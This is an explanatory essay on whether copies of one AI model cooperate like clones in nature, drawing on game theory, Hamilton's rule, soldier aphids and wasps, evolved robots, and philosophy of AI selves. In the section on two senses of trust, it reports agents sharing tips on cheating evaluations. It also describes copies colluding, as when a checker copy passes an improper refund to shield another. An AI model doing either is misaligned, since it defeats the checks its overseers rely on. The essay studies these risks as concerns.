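# Whether identical copies of one AI model can be trusted to cooperate like kin

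## What are copies of an AI model, and why expect them to cooperate?

Copies of an AI model are separate running instances of one trained program. Companies now run many of them as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. Because every copy starts from the same program, some writers compare copies to clones or close kin in nature and expect them to cooperate as clones and kin often do.

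### Weights, copies and context

A company might run a thousand copies of one language model, with 600 writing and testing software, 150 ordering supplies and 250 answering customers. All of them use the same set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. Developers set the weights through training, adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output is close to what they want. After that, ordinary use does not change them. When a customer writes in, the company's software starts a copy, which is a running instance of the model with the same weights as the others but its own input.

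That input is text called the copy's context. A support copy's context might begin with instructions from the company (be polite, refund anything under $50, pass larger claims to a person), followed by the customer's messages and the order record. From this text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The context is a copy's only source of information about what is currently happening. If a purchasing copy's context includes news that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, the coding copies don't have that news until software adds it to their contexts.

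A context normally lasts for one session. To let a copy pick up its work the next day, the company adds memory in the form of stored notes, which the software puts back into the context when a new session starts. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI Through an LLM Lens*, Hewson describes such storage as a workaround for language models' lack of persistent memory. Hewson also regards any instance of a model as a copy of any other, "potentially up to the context".

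Fine-tuning is a different kind of change because it alters the weights, perhaps only slightly. If the company trains its model further on ten thousand of its best support conversations, the 250 support agents that run on the fine-tuned model are no longer exact copies of the agents in purchasing.

Two copies share everything that training put into the weights, including knowledge, skills, habits and blind spots. They do not share contexts, memories, tools, permissions or the random choices the software makes when it picks tokens. Any of these differences can lead to divergence, where copies that started alike come to differ in behaviour or goals.

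### How alike two copies can be

Two copies with the same weights and exactly the same input are at one end of the scale. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, list what has to match for this to happen: the underlying model, its quantization (a rounding of the weights that reduces the computing resources the model needs), the software that organises the agent's steps, and the instructions. They think an agent will rarely meet its exact double in practice.

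Even identical copies may act differently, because the software draws each copy's tokens separately. *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven language models each attempted the same simulation task three times with the same tools. No two of the 21 sessions ran alike, even when the model was the same. One session failed to complete the task, although the same model completed it in its other two attempts. An operator can reduce this variation by making the software always choose the most likely token.

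Most of the thousand copies in the example have the same weights but different instructions, conversations or memories. A fork is an intermediate case, in which an operator duplicates a copy and its whole context partway through its work, so the two agents share a past but diverge from then on. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) treats forks, shared weights and shared context as separate conditions, since a model might respond differently to each.

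Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how copies of one model can act differently when given different instructions. In this week-long experiment, agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and how, and the answers went into the instructions for that person's agent. In the market whose deals the employees honoured, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so each of the 186 deals was between copies of the same model. The copies haggled with each other, as when a seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The two agents had identical weights, but they argued for different prices because they were working for different people.

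Employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices after the researchers controlled for the asking prices those employees had set. Changing the weights made a clearer difference. In parallel markets, some agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item. Opus and Haiku belong to the same model family but have different weights, so they are not copies of each other. The market was a good-natured office experiment with little at stake, so these results may be weak evidence about how copies behave under real pressure.

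Among agents that descend from one model, fine-tuned relatives differ the most. *You Only Align Once* (2026) compares two populations of 100 agents that received the same instructions to act as exploiters. Only their weights differed, because the researchers had fine-tuned one population towards cooperation. The fine-tuned agents behaved very differently from the unmodified ones, so identical instructions do not make up for different weights. The researchers trained for the trait they measured, though, so a company that fine-tunes a model for good phone manners should expect a smaller, or at least less predictable, effect on cooperation.

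### How often copies meet

Direct counts of how often copies meet are hard to find, but market concentration gives a rough idea. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If every agent ran on exactly one of three families, two agents picked at random would share a family at least a third of the time, whatever each family's share. Kundu and colleagues say it is already common for interacting agents to run on the same family, if not the same system, partly because users all choose among the few most capable models.

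Models in the same family are less closely related than copies with the same weights, and many agents combine several models. A survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 59% of deployed agents coordinate several models and 41% use only one. Some teams keep an old model running alongside its replacement because their software depends on how the old one behaves. So when two companies' agents meet, only some of the models inside them may be copies of each other. Agents are still getting more places to meet. For example, *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, drew 2.6 million registered agents.

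Within one organisation, copies of a model interact because someone arranges it. Anthropic had a swarm of coordinating agents, all running on its model Mythos Preview, search software for security flaws, and compared the swarm with agents on the same model that worked separately. The swarm found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the swarm processed about four times as much text. About half of the flaws it found were outside the directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the amount of text processed. The swarm's main advantage seems to have been that its members could move to wherever flaws were easiest to find.

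### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Copies that work side by side can help one another, but sometimes one can gain at another's expense. Suppose two of the company's coding copies share a server for testing their programs. Each can cooperate by running only the tests it needs, or defect by flooding the queue with its own tests. Points measure how well each copy's own task goes.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
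|---|---|---|
| **Copy cooperates** | 2 for the copy, 2 for the partner | 0 for the copy, 3 for the partner |
| **Copy defects** | 3 for the copy, 0 for the partner | 1 for the copy, 1 for the partner |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between private and common advantage. A copy gains one point by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. In both cases, the partner loses two points. In general, defecting means taking a private gain that causes a larger loss to the partner or the group. If both copies defect to gain the extra point, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

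### The argument for trust

Those who expect copies to cooperate can reply that copies of one model are not really in this position. Their argument has three steps:

1. Copies with the same weights have the same goals.
2. Agents with the same goals have nothing to fight over.
3. Agents with nothing to fight over cooperate.

A goal here means an outcome that a copy's choices consistently favour, whether or not the copy has feelings. Suppose both coding copies care only about the company's software as a whole, so each counts the sum of both copies' points in the table. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 to each of them, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating now earns a copy one point more than defecting, whether its partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (3 instead of 2), so there is no longer a dilemma, even though the server and the queue are unchanged.

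In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a Google in which copies of one AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers. This Google has "no principal-agent problem", the economists' term for employees who pursue their own aims at the employer's expense. Patel is 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had earlier made a related case about software emulations of human brains, whose copies would start out with the same motives. The idea has some support from biology. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours self-sacrifice more readily the more closely two organisms are related, and clones are as closely related as organisms can be.

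The step from shared weights to shared goals seems the weakest. The two agents that haggled over the bike had the same weights, but their users wanted opposite things from the price. Even if both agents had the same goal of serving their user well, they pursued different outcomes because they had different users. The step from shared goals to cooperation also has a gap. Two purchasing copies with the same aim can both order the same part because neither knows what the other has done. This gap is less serious because better communication would fix it, whereas communication would not remove a conflict over the price of a bike.

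It also matters why a copy cooperates. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent helping a copy only because the two share goals should stop once their interests diverge. An agent that cares about its group for the group's own sake should keep helping, even when the copy's reward is opposed to its own. The three-step argument supports only cooperation based on shared goals, so it is no stronger than the claim that those goals stay the same.

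The cells of a body begin with the same genome, but this does not guarantee that they keep cooperating. In cancer, somatic mutations, which are changes in the DNA of single cells during life, can lead some cells to multiply at the expense of the rest. Similarly, shared weights may not guarantee that copies of an AI model keep cooperating once context, memory or fine-tuning has made them different.

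### Two senses of trust

So far, trust has meant that copies can rely on one another. For example, a coding copy that holds back on the shared server can trust its partner not to flood the queue. Whether people can rely on a group of copies is a separate question, and the answer may be different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. Discussing incidents in which OpenAI models cooperated during training, Perrault and Wilder say it may have helped that the agents were "largely duplicates of one another". They leave open whether the agents treated their interests as shared or whether similar agents just find it easier to guess one another's moves, but either way, the result was unwelcome to the people in charge.

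Kundu and colleagues therefore warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and Hewson calls cooperative abilities "inherently dual-use". Suppose the company with a thousand copies assigns one copy in its support department to check the refunds that another grants. If the checker lets an improper refund through to spare its fellow copy, the two have cooperated, but the company has lost money and its check has failed.

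## Why do genetically identical organisms cooperate?

Biologists explain cooperation among clones through kin selection, a form of natural selection in which a gene spreads because its carriers help relatives who also carry it. The helpers may leave fewer offspring, or none. The theory predicts that clones should help each other more than other relatives do, but only under certain conditions, some of which have no obvious counterpart among copies of an AI model.

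### Counting copies of a gene

Suppose a gene makes an animal give up one offspring so that its full sibling can raise two more. A biology textbook from Macmillan works out such cases by counting copies of the gene. Each offspring has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so giving up one loses half a copy on average. The sibling also has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and if it does, each of its offspring has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Each extra niece or nephew therefore adds a quarter of a copy on average, so two of them exactly replace the half copy lost.

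If the sibling is a clone, it is certain to carry the helper's gene for helping. Each of its extra offspring then inherits half a copy on average, just as the helper's own would. A helper that gives up one offspring so that its clone can have two more therefore loses half a copy and gains a whole one, so the gene will spread.

The biologist William D. Hamilton gave the general condition in 1964. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the rule gives these results:

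| Recipient | r | rb | Compared with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 2 | Selection favours helping |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1 | Helping breaks even |
| Cousin | 1/8 | 1/4 | Selection favours not helping |

Between clones, Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c, so help should spread whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. When one of the two coding copies sharing a test server held back, it lost one point and its partner gained two, the same figures as in the table. If copies of a model were related in Hamilton's sense, they would belong in the table's top row.

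### Relatedness depends on who is competing

It is tempting to read r as the share of DNA that two animals have in common. But members of a species have most of their DNA in common anyway, and a gene spreads only by becoming more common than its alternatives. Helping a partner who is no likelier than anyone else to carry the gene does nothing for it. Relatedness therefore has to compare the partner with the rest of the population, as in a formula from *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022):

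r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Here Q is the chance that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene, and Q̄ is the same chance for two random members of the population. If partners match 90% of the time and random pairs 80% of the time, r is 0.1/0.2, or one half. If partners also match 80% of the time, r is zero, even though most helpers share the gene with their partners. When partners match less often than random pairs, r is negative.

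Biologists also calculate relatedness as a regression coefficient, which is the slope of the line that best fits a set of points. Each point represents one animal, with its cooperativeness on the horizontal axis and its partner's on the vertical axis. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) gives the slope for siblings as the covariance of the two values divided by the variance of the animal's own. A slope of 1 means an animal's partner tends to differ from the average by as much as the animal does, and a slope of 0 means an animal's own value does not help predict its partner's.

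Neither calculation works in a population that consists of a single clone. Every pair matches, so the first formula becomes 0/0, and the second divides by a variance of zero. Such a population may be full of helpers or have none, but selection can't change that because there is no alternative gene to favour. The textbook relatedness of 1 for clones applies to a clone that competes with other clones.

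Suppose one member of the clone has a mutation that stops it helping. It still matches its neighbours at every other gene, perhaps tens of thousands of them, but none of the neighbours shares its version of the gene that changed. The mutant keeps the resources it would have used to help, and only neighbours without the mutation lose the benefit. For this gene r is about zero, so selection within the group favours the mutant, as can happen when a cell in the body mutates.

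### Soldiers that never breed

Some of the most extreme helpers in nature are clones. For part of their life cycle, aphids reproduce without mating, so one mother can found a colony of copies of herself. In some species, some members of the colony are soldiers that defend the rest, and in certain cases these soldiers never breed.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Patrolling and Cleaning*, filmed soldiers of the aphid *Ceratovacuna lanigera* on leaves from Fuzhou in China. Of the 200 individuals they counted, 67% were patrolling the leaf and 20.5% were clearing away hardened honeydew, the sugary waste that aphids produce. Others removed corpses or used the horns on their heads to attack the eggshells of predatory flies. Soldiers sometimes worked together on a single drop of honeydew or a single eggshell, and over 80% continued their task for more than a minute.

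A female *Copidosoma floridanum* wasp usually lays one male and one female egg inside a moth egg. As the caterpillar grows, each wasp egg divides into 1,000 to 2,000 genetically identical embryos. Most become larvae that feed on the caterpillar and emerge as adult wasps. The rest become soldiers with large jaws, which attack rival parasites inside the caterpillar and die there without reproducing. According to *The weird eusociality of polyembryonic parasites* (Whyte, 2021), the soldiers develop from embryos that never receive any germ cells, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. An animal's body separates its reproductive cells from the rest by the same mechanism, so a soldier is to its clone roughly what a skin cell is to a body.

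The female soldiers also kill most of the male larvae in their caterpillar. The males are their brothers, not their clones, and earlier researchers saw the killing as a conflict between the sexes. Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019), in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive*, argue that it benefits the dead males' genes as well. A few males can fertilise all the females that emerge, and each male killed leaves food for another female, who can mate with his surviving clones. Their model predicted about as many surviving males as they found, 40 to 120 among roughly 2,000 adult wasps. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the prediction depends on how many females one male can fertilise, which the researchers assumed.

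The soldiers also don't always treat closer relatives better. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, put single soldiers next to embryos of the opposite sex in 244 trials. They expected more attacks on distant relatives but found more on close ones. They could only speculate about why, but one possibility is that the behaviour is a side effect of how soldiers recognise other species.

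### Clones that do not help

A shared genome is not enough to produce soldiers, because most aphids form clones but only about 80 of more than 5,100 known species have soldiers. Pike, Whitfield and Foster (2007), in *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, studied this difference between species within a single genus, whose members all form clones inside galls, the hollow growths they cause on poplar trees.

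The aphids *Pemphigus spyrothecae* and *Pemphigus populi* are both clonal, but only *P. spyrothecae* has soldiers, so relatedness can't explain the difference. *P. spyrothecae* occupies its gall for five to six months. The gall develops a small hole through which predators can enter, and in August soldiers make up about 43% of the aphids inside. *P. populi* spends about two months in a completely sealed gall. In the galls that researchers monitored, the winged aphids all left on the day the galls opened, and a day later 87% of those galls contained predators, intruding aphids or deadly fungus. Pike and colleagues call these two ways of life "stay and fight" and "hide and run". A soldier in a sealed gall would have no intruders to fight, so the benefit of its help (b in Hamilton's rule) would be close to zero.

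The fertilised eggs of nine-banded armadillos always split, so every litter consists of identical siblings. Yet *What makes each of us unique?* (2024) describes the animals as solitary foragers. Animals that feed alone may have few chances to help one another, however closely related they are.

Clones can compete directly. The horned aphid *Astegopteryx bambusae* feeds on bamboo, where finding a new feeding site can take from 20 minutes to several hours. A wandering aphid may instead butt a feeding one until one of them gives way. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, genotyped 75 pairs of duellists and found that 42 pairs were clones. Duels between clones lasted as long as the others, and relatedness had no detectable effect on who won. The older aphid won 83% of the duels between aphids of different ages.

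Uematsu and colleagues suspect that the duels are a form of cooperation. They last about three minutes and cause no visible injuries, and when a young aphid gives up its place to an older clone-mate that is closer to breeding, this may help spread the genes they share. Alternatively, bigger aphids may simply win. An observer who saw only the butting could not tell whether the two clones were in conflict or had a quick, low-risk way of deciding who should eat.

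### When relatives compete

Competition between relatives can cancel the benefit of helping, even where conditions seem ideal for kin selection. For example, when young animals settle close to home, neighbours tend to be relatives. But if a patch of ground has room for only 100 adults, a helper that enables its neighbour to raise two more young does not make room for them. The extra young take places from others on the same patch, who are just as likely to be the helper's relatives, so the helper's genes gain nothing to make up for what it gave up by helping.

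The biologist Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that the two effects can cancel exactly. *Kin selection of time travel* (2023) explains that in Taylor's model, young that travel less have more relatives around them but also compete with more of them, so how far they travel doesn't affect how much altruism selection favours. Van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, consider this the most important refinement of kin selection theory. For selection to favour altruism, animals must be more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with. The formula for r gives the same answer if Q̄ describes the helper's actual competitors, since r is zero when those competitors match the helper as often as its partners do.

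*Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* (2022) lists several things that can stop competition between relatives from cancelling the benefit of helping them, including groups that can grow, groups that can spread into empty sites, and relatives that move away together. Soldier aphids seem to benefit from something similar, because the colony they protect produces winged aphids that leave to live elsewhere. On average, about 128 left each *P. spyrothecae* gall over a season.

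### Robots that evolved to share

Hamilton's rule is hard to test precisely in wild animals because costs and benefits are hard to measure. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) avoided this problem by simulating small wheeled robots whose costs and benefits the researchers could set.

Groups of eight robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or share it equally among the other seven. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the 33 connection weights in its small neural network. A population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups, and a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to the rewards it ended up with. The simulation ran for 500 generations, mutating the genes and occasionally recombining them to produce each new generation.

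The researchers varied relatedness by changing how many members of a group were clones. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one outsider gave about 0.75, and eight randomly chosen robots gave 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations.

Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing should spread when r is greater than c/b, and the results matched this in every case. Sharing became common above the threshold and nearly disappeared below it. When r equalled c/b, the robots kept sharing about half of their food, as they had at the start. Separate populations also diverged there, with more than ten times as much variation between them as on either side of the threshold. Both results are expected when selection favours neither sharing nor keeping food.

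The rule held even though single mutations often had large effects, whereas many derivations of the rule assume small ones. But the test was easy in one respect, because a shared item was always worth the same whatever the other robots did, so costs and benefits added up. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar contrast in a different task. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help a great deal, while robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance.

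### How general is the rule?

Biologists still argue about how far Hamilton's rule applies. Van Veelen and colleagues describe views ranging from that of Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who hold that the rule almost never applies, to that of Abbot and many co-authors, who think the theory behind it is as general as natural selection. The dispute is about inclusive fitness, which adds up the effects of an organism's behaviour on its own reproduction and on that of others, weighting each effect by relatedness.

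Much of the disagreement comes from two ways of defining b and c. The first uses how many offspring each animal would have had if the helper had acted differently. The rule can then fail, for instance when help is useful only if others help too. If two soldiers can move a drop of honeydew that neither could move alone, there is no fixed benefit per helper to put into the formula. The second fits a linear statistical model to the reproduction of the whole population. The rule then always gives the right direction of change, but critics object that this makes it a tautology.

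Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees that the statistical version is close to a tautology. Birch compares it to saying that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes, which is true but doesn't help forecast the winner. Birch still defends the rule as a way of sorting explanations, because it implies that a costly trait can spread by selection only if the benefits go to relatives. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a family of rules, from simple to complex, to match the different ways behaviour can affect reproduction. A commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), welcomes the added realism but notes that the new version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either.

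Birch points out that both sides of the dispute accept that kin selection occurs. The case for cooperation among clones therefore holds whichever side is right, although the exact threshold at which helping is advantageous may not.

### From shared genes to shared rewards

Waibel's robots show most clearly that a shared genome does not by itself produce cooperation. In the groups of eight clones, the robots were identical from the first generation, yet they began by sharing only about half of their food, just as the unrelated robots did, because their genes were random. Where sharing was advantageous, they came to share more because selection favoured genomes that made robots share, generation after generation. Soldier aphids evolved in a similar way, but selection can also leave a clonal species without any soldiers, as *P. populi* shows.

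Copies of an AI model resemble each other as closely as those first robots did, but their resemblance has no such history. A model may well learn to help its copies if training rewards it for doing so, or if it learns to be helpful in general. Kinship would not be the cause in either case, so cooperation among clones in nature gives little reason by itself to expect copies to cooperate.

A developer could, however, make kinship part of the training reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) did this in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, using simple agents that learn by trial and error. They gave each agent a "genotype", a short string of numbers, and defined two agents' similarity, h, as the share of positions where their strings match. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff.

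In the game between the two coding copies, suppose their strings match at three of four positions, so that h is 0.75. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 and defecting is worth 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75. Cooperating is better by half a point either way. In general, it is better when hb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r. A similar threshold appears in decision theory when an agent knows how closely its choices match its partner's.

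Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each six-digit string of zeros and ones, and had them play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. Each agent could tell its opponents apart but could not see their strings. The agents learned from experience to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect against the rest. When the researchers rewarded each agent for its own payoff alone, they all defected. Their strings were as similar as before, so the cooperation had come from the reward.

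In another experiment, the agents could not tell their opponents apart, so each had to treat them all alike. The researchers put them into eight communities of eight, and all the agents in a community shared the same string. Cooperation was more common when agents played mostly within their own community, much as kin selection would predict for animals that stay near where they were born. But these agents did not reproduce or compete for places, so the cancellation that Taylor found could not arise. The researchers have so far tried their reward only in simple games like these, and they plan to move on to a simulated world where agents forage, fight and have offspring.

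Their similarity also differs from Hamilton's relatedness in that it isn't measured relative to the population. Two of the 64 strings picked at random match at about half of their positions, so the reward counts about half of an average stranger's payoff, while Hamilton's relatedness would count none of it. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, these agents would cooperate with an average stranger, whereas natural selection would favour defecting.

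## Do copies with the same weights want the same things?

Copies with the same weights can pursue different outcomes, although the argument for trusting them begins with the claim that they have the same goals. Two copies given the same instruction will usually pursue it in much the same way. But if the instruction favours different outcomes depending on which copy carries it out, that similarity may lead them to work against each other.

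### Goals that contain "I"

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, imagines an agent with a goal such as "gain resources". In Skalse's terms, a utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and an agent optimises the function by pushing the world towards states with higher numbers. If two copies of the agent share an environment, each pushes towards states where it, rather than the other, holds the resources, so they optimise different utility functions even though they run the same code.

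In the comments on the post, Robert Miles adds that such code doesn't define a utility function until someone specifies which agent is running it, because "I" and "me" refer to nothing before then. Another commenter, Vaniver, imagines two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet. They end up fighting over dollars because the desire they share refers to a different wallet for each of them.

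Philosophers call self-referring goals like these indexical. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defines an indexical goal as one that counts as achieved only if the agent achieves it personally. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend reaches the top. The paper suggests that an AI system that learns to be helpful may similarly want to be the one who helps, not just want the user to get help. Copies with that goal would be separate agents, indifferent to one another's success. The difference would be hard to spot in ordinary use, because a support copy working alone would probably send the same replies with either goal.

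A goal may refer to a particular agent even if it doesn't contain the word "I". Linda Linsefors, also replying to Skalse, notes that two agents that learn from rewards each pursue their own reward signal, and these signals are physically distinct. Chris van Merwijk goes further and argues that two identical worms have different utility functions merely because they are in different places. The commenter philh objects that the worms might be optimising the same function through different actions. A difference in location does seem too little to show that two agents have different goals. Two robots that clean different rooms of a house act differently, but they come into conflict only if each favours its own room.

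### A bargain between two copies

Suppose one copy bargains for a buyer who will pay up to $100, and another bargains for a seller who will accept as little as $60. Any price between these limits divides a $40 gain between the two clients. At $70, for example, the buyer gains $30 and the seller gains $10. Both copies have the same instruction, to maximise their client's share. They both want a deal, since neither client gains anything without one, but they want different prices because each extra dollar the buyer pays goes to the seller. If the copies swapped contexts, each would argue for the client it had been bargaining against.

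The two copies would still disagree over the price if each cared somewhat about the other side's gain. An agent that counted three quarters of its partner's payoff did better by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two coding copies. If the buyer's copy counts three quarters of the seller's gain, it values a price p at (100 − p) + 0.75(p − 60), which simplifies to 55 − 0.25p. That value is still highest at the lowest price, although each dollar off is now worth only 25 cents to the copy. The results differ because cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the partner more than the cooperator gives up, whereas a lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer. The copy would stop caring about the price only if it counted both gains equally, and its client might then reasonably want a different agent.

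Partial concern for the other side's client makes more difference when hard bargaining could destroy the deal. Suppose an item is worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller. The seller offers it for $80, and the buyer's copy can hold out for $70 at a 20% risk that the seller walks away. If the copy counts only its client's gain, holding out is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 and accepting is worth 20, so it holds out. If it also counts three quarters of the seller's gain, holding out is worth 0.8 × (30 + 7.5) = 30 and accepting is worth 20 + 15 = 35, so it accepts. Copies that care somewhat about each other's clients might therefore close more deals while still arguing about the price.

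### Goals without an "I"

Copies that share an impersonal goal, such as curing a disease, have no such conflict, because both value a cure equally whichever of them finds it. They can still clash if they have different information. Suppose two research copies work in a laboratory that can afford only one drug trial. The first has read animal studies and estimates a 60% chance of success for drug A and 30% for drug B. The second has read patient records and estimates 20% for A and 50% for B. Each copy estimates that testing the other's preferred drug would lower the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so each has a reason to commit the budget first.

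This is worse than two purchasing copies ordering the same part by accident, since each research copy gains by blocking the other. But the remedy is similar. If the copies exchange their files, they should reach similar estimates, because copies with the same weights tend to draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. Each has to trust the other to share everything relevant, which may be difficult if each is convinced that the other is about to waste the budget.

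A shared impersonal goal is therefore a much better reason to trust copies to cooperate than shared weights are. But the copies have to keep sharing that goal, and a copy's goals can drift over a long conversation.

### Choosing before knowing which copy one is

A commenter called cousin_it replied to Skalse that only agents that "aren't very smart" would end up in conflict like this. In cousin_it's view, a very smart agent would change its own goals before it had observed anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of all the copies' selfish utilities, with each weight equal to its probability of turning out to be that copy.

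In the bargaining example, an agent that is equally likely to represent either side would value a price at 0.5(100 − p) + 0.5(p − 60), which is 20 whatever the price. Both copies would then care only about reaching a deal. But if the agent has a 60% chance of representing the buyer, the sum becomes 36 − 0.2p, which is highest at $60. Both copies would favour that price, and the seller would gain nothing from the sale.

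Skalse agrees that agents with different goals have a reason to cooperate when conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation, but objects that this is true of any agents. The same argument could therefore show that two very intelligent agents will rarely have different utility functions. In response, cousin_it points out that copies reason identically until they observe something different, so they can adopt the same compromise without negotiating. Whether matching reasoning is enough to make cooperation rational is a question for decision theory.

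Van Merwijk has more practical objections. An agent may be unable to change its code before it has observed anything, for instance because it has to reprogram itself through an external device. It may not know that it has copies. Changing its goals may also require a different architecture, as it would for two human sociopaths who decided to adopt the average of their goals. In reply, cousin_it says the argument was mostly about idealised agents.

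The first objection seems especially strong for language models. A copy computes nothing until it has a context, and the bargaining copy's context already specifies its client. The copy therefore can't weigh both clients' interests before it represents one of them, and it ordinarily can't rewrite its weights anyway. The developer can weigh both during training, and could reward the model for the combined result of both roles. The copies would then share a goal because the developer chose it.

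### What a copy might count as itself

If a copy took "I" to mean the whole model, "my client" might include both the buyer and the seller, and the conflict over the price would disappear. So the effect of a self-referring goal depends on how far the self extends. *The Pando Problem* (2025) compares the question to one about Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk can count as an individual, and so can the grove. The essay describes several possible selves for an AI, which would divide up the two bargaining agents differently:

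| What "I" covers | The buyer's and seller's agents |
|---|---|
| One conversation | Two selves |
| The model, meaning all copies with the same weights | One self |
| The character, or persona, that the model adopts | One self if both have the same persona, even on different weights |
| The model family | One self, together with older and newer versions |
| All similar AI systems | One self, together with other companies' models |

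The essay argues that game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. It invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the right hand fence with the left. A real fight is almost impossible, because one brain knows what both hands are about to do. Copies in separate conversations don't share knowledge this way. A copy acting for a buyer, for example, can't see what the copy acting for the seller is planning.

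Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask in *Where is the Mind?* which of these things, if any, is a mind. One objection to choosing the model is that it behaves too differently across conversations for a single set of beliefs and desires to describe it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on several servers and each server handles many conversations. Of these older candidates, they favour the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation. Within a conversation, a model carries forward more than the text. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found it had planned to end on "rabbit" before it began the line. If each virtual instance is a mind, the two bargaining agents are two minds with the same weights.

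The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to identify the mind with the "thread" of a conversation, which continues even if a company switches to a different model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin object that the new model receives only the transcript, so it may lose plans the old one had made, such as which rhyme to use. They also take seriously two views that identify the mind partly by its persona. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal of how much a model favours a task. When the model had its usual assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but with an evil persona it was strong for phishing. If a prompt is enough to bring out such a persona, two copies with the same weights could have opposite preferences, even about things other than themselves.

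Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) take a contrasting view in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*. They identify a self by its contents (its present memories, beliefs and goals) and by how these guide its behaviour. They argue that two systems with the same contents have the same interests, although each is a separate subject whose life may go well or badly. On this view, Skalse's two agents would seem to have the same interest in gaining resources, even though each can gain more only if the other has less. This may be a reasonable way to describe interests, but it poorly predicts whether the agents will fight.

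The self may also be a matter of degree. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes that an agent should value an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's pattern of information each one carries. Egoism gives the agent a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while utilitarianism gives everyone 1. Hendrycks puts the right weights somewhere between these. He divides the credit for each piece of information among all who carry it, so widely shared knowledge adds little to anyone's weight.

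In the company with a thousand copies, suppose a copy's pattern consists of ten equal pieces of information, eight in the weights and two in its private memory. All thousand copies carry the first eight pieces, so a copy would value itself at (8/1000 + 2)/10, or 0.2008, and any other copy at (8/1000)/10, or 0.0008. Its own wellbeing would matter to it about 250 times as much as another copy's. The other 999 copies together would still count about four times as much as it does, so it might make a sacrifice for the whole group that it would not make for one other copy. Hamilton's relatedness similarly discounts genes that the whole population shares.

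Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care about others in roughly this way. But the formula is a proposal about what they should value, and it is not evidence that any existing model has those values.

### Changing what a model calls "I"

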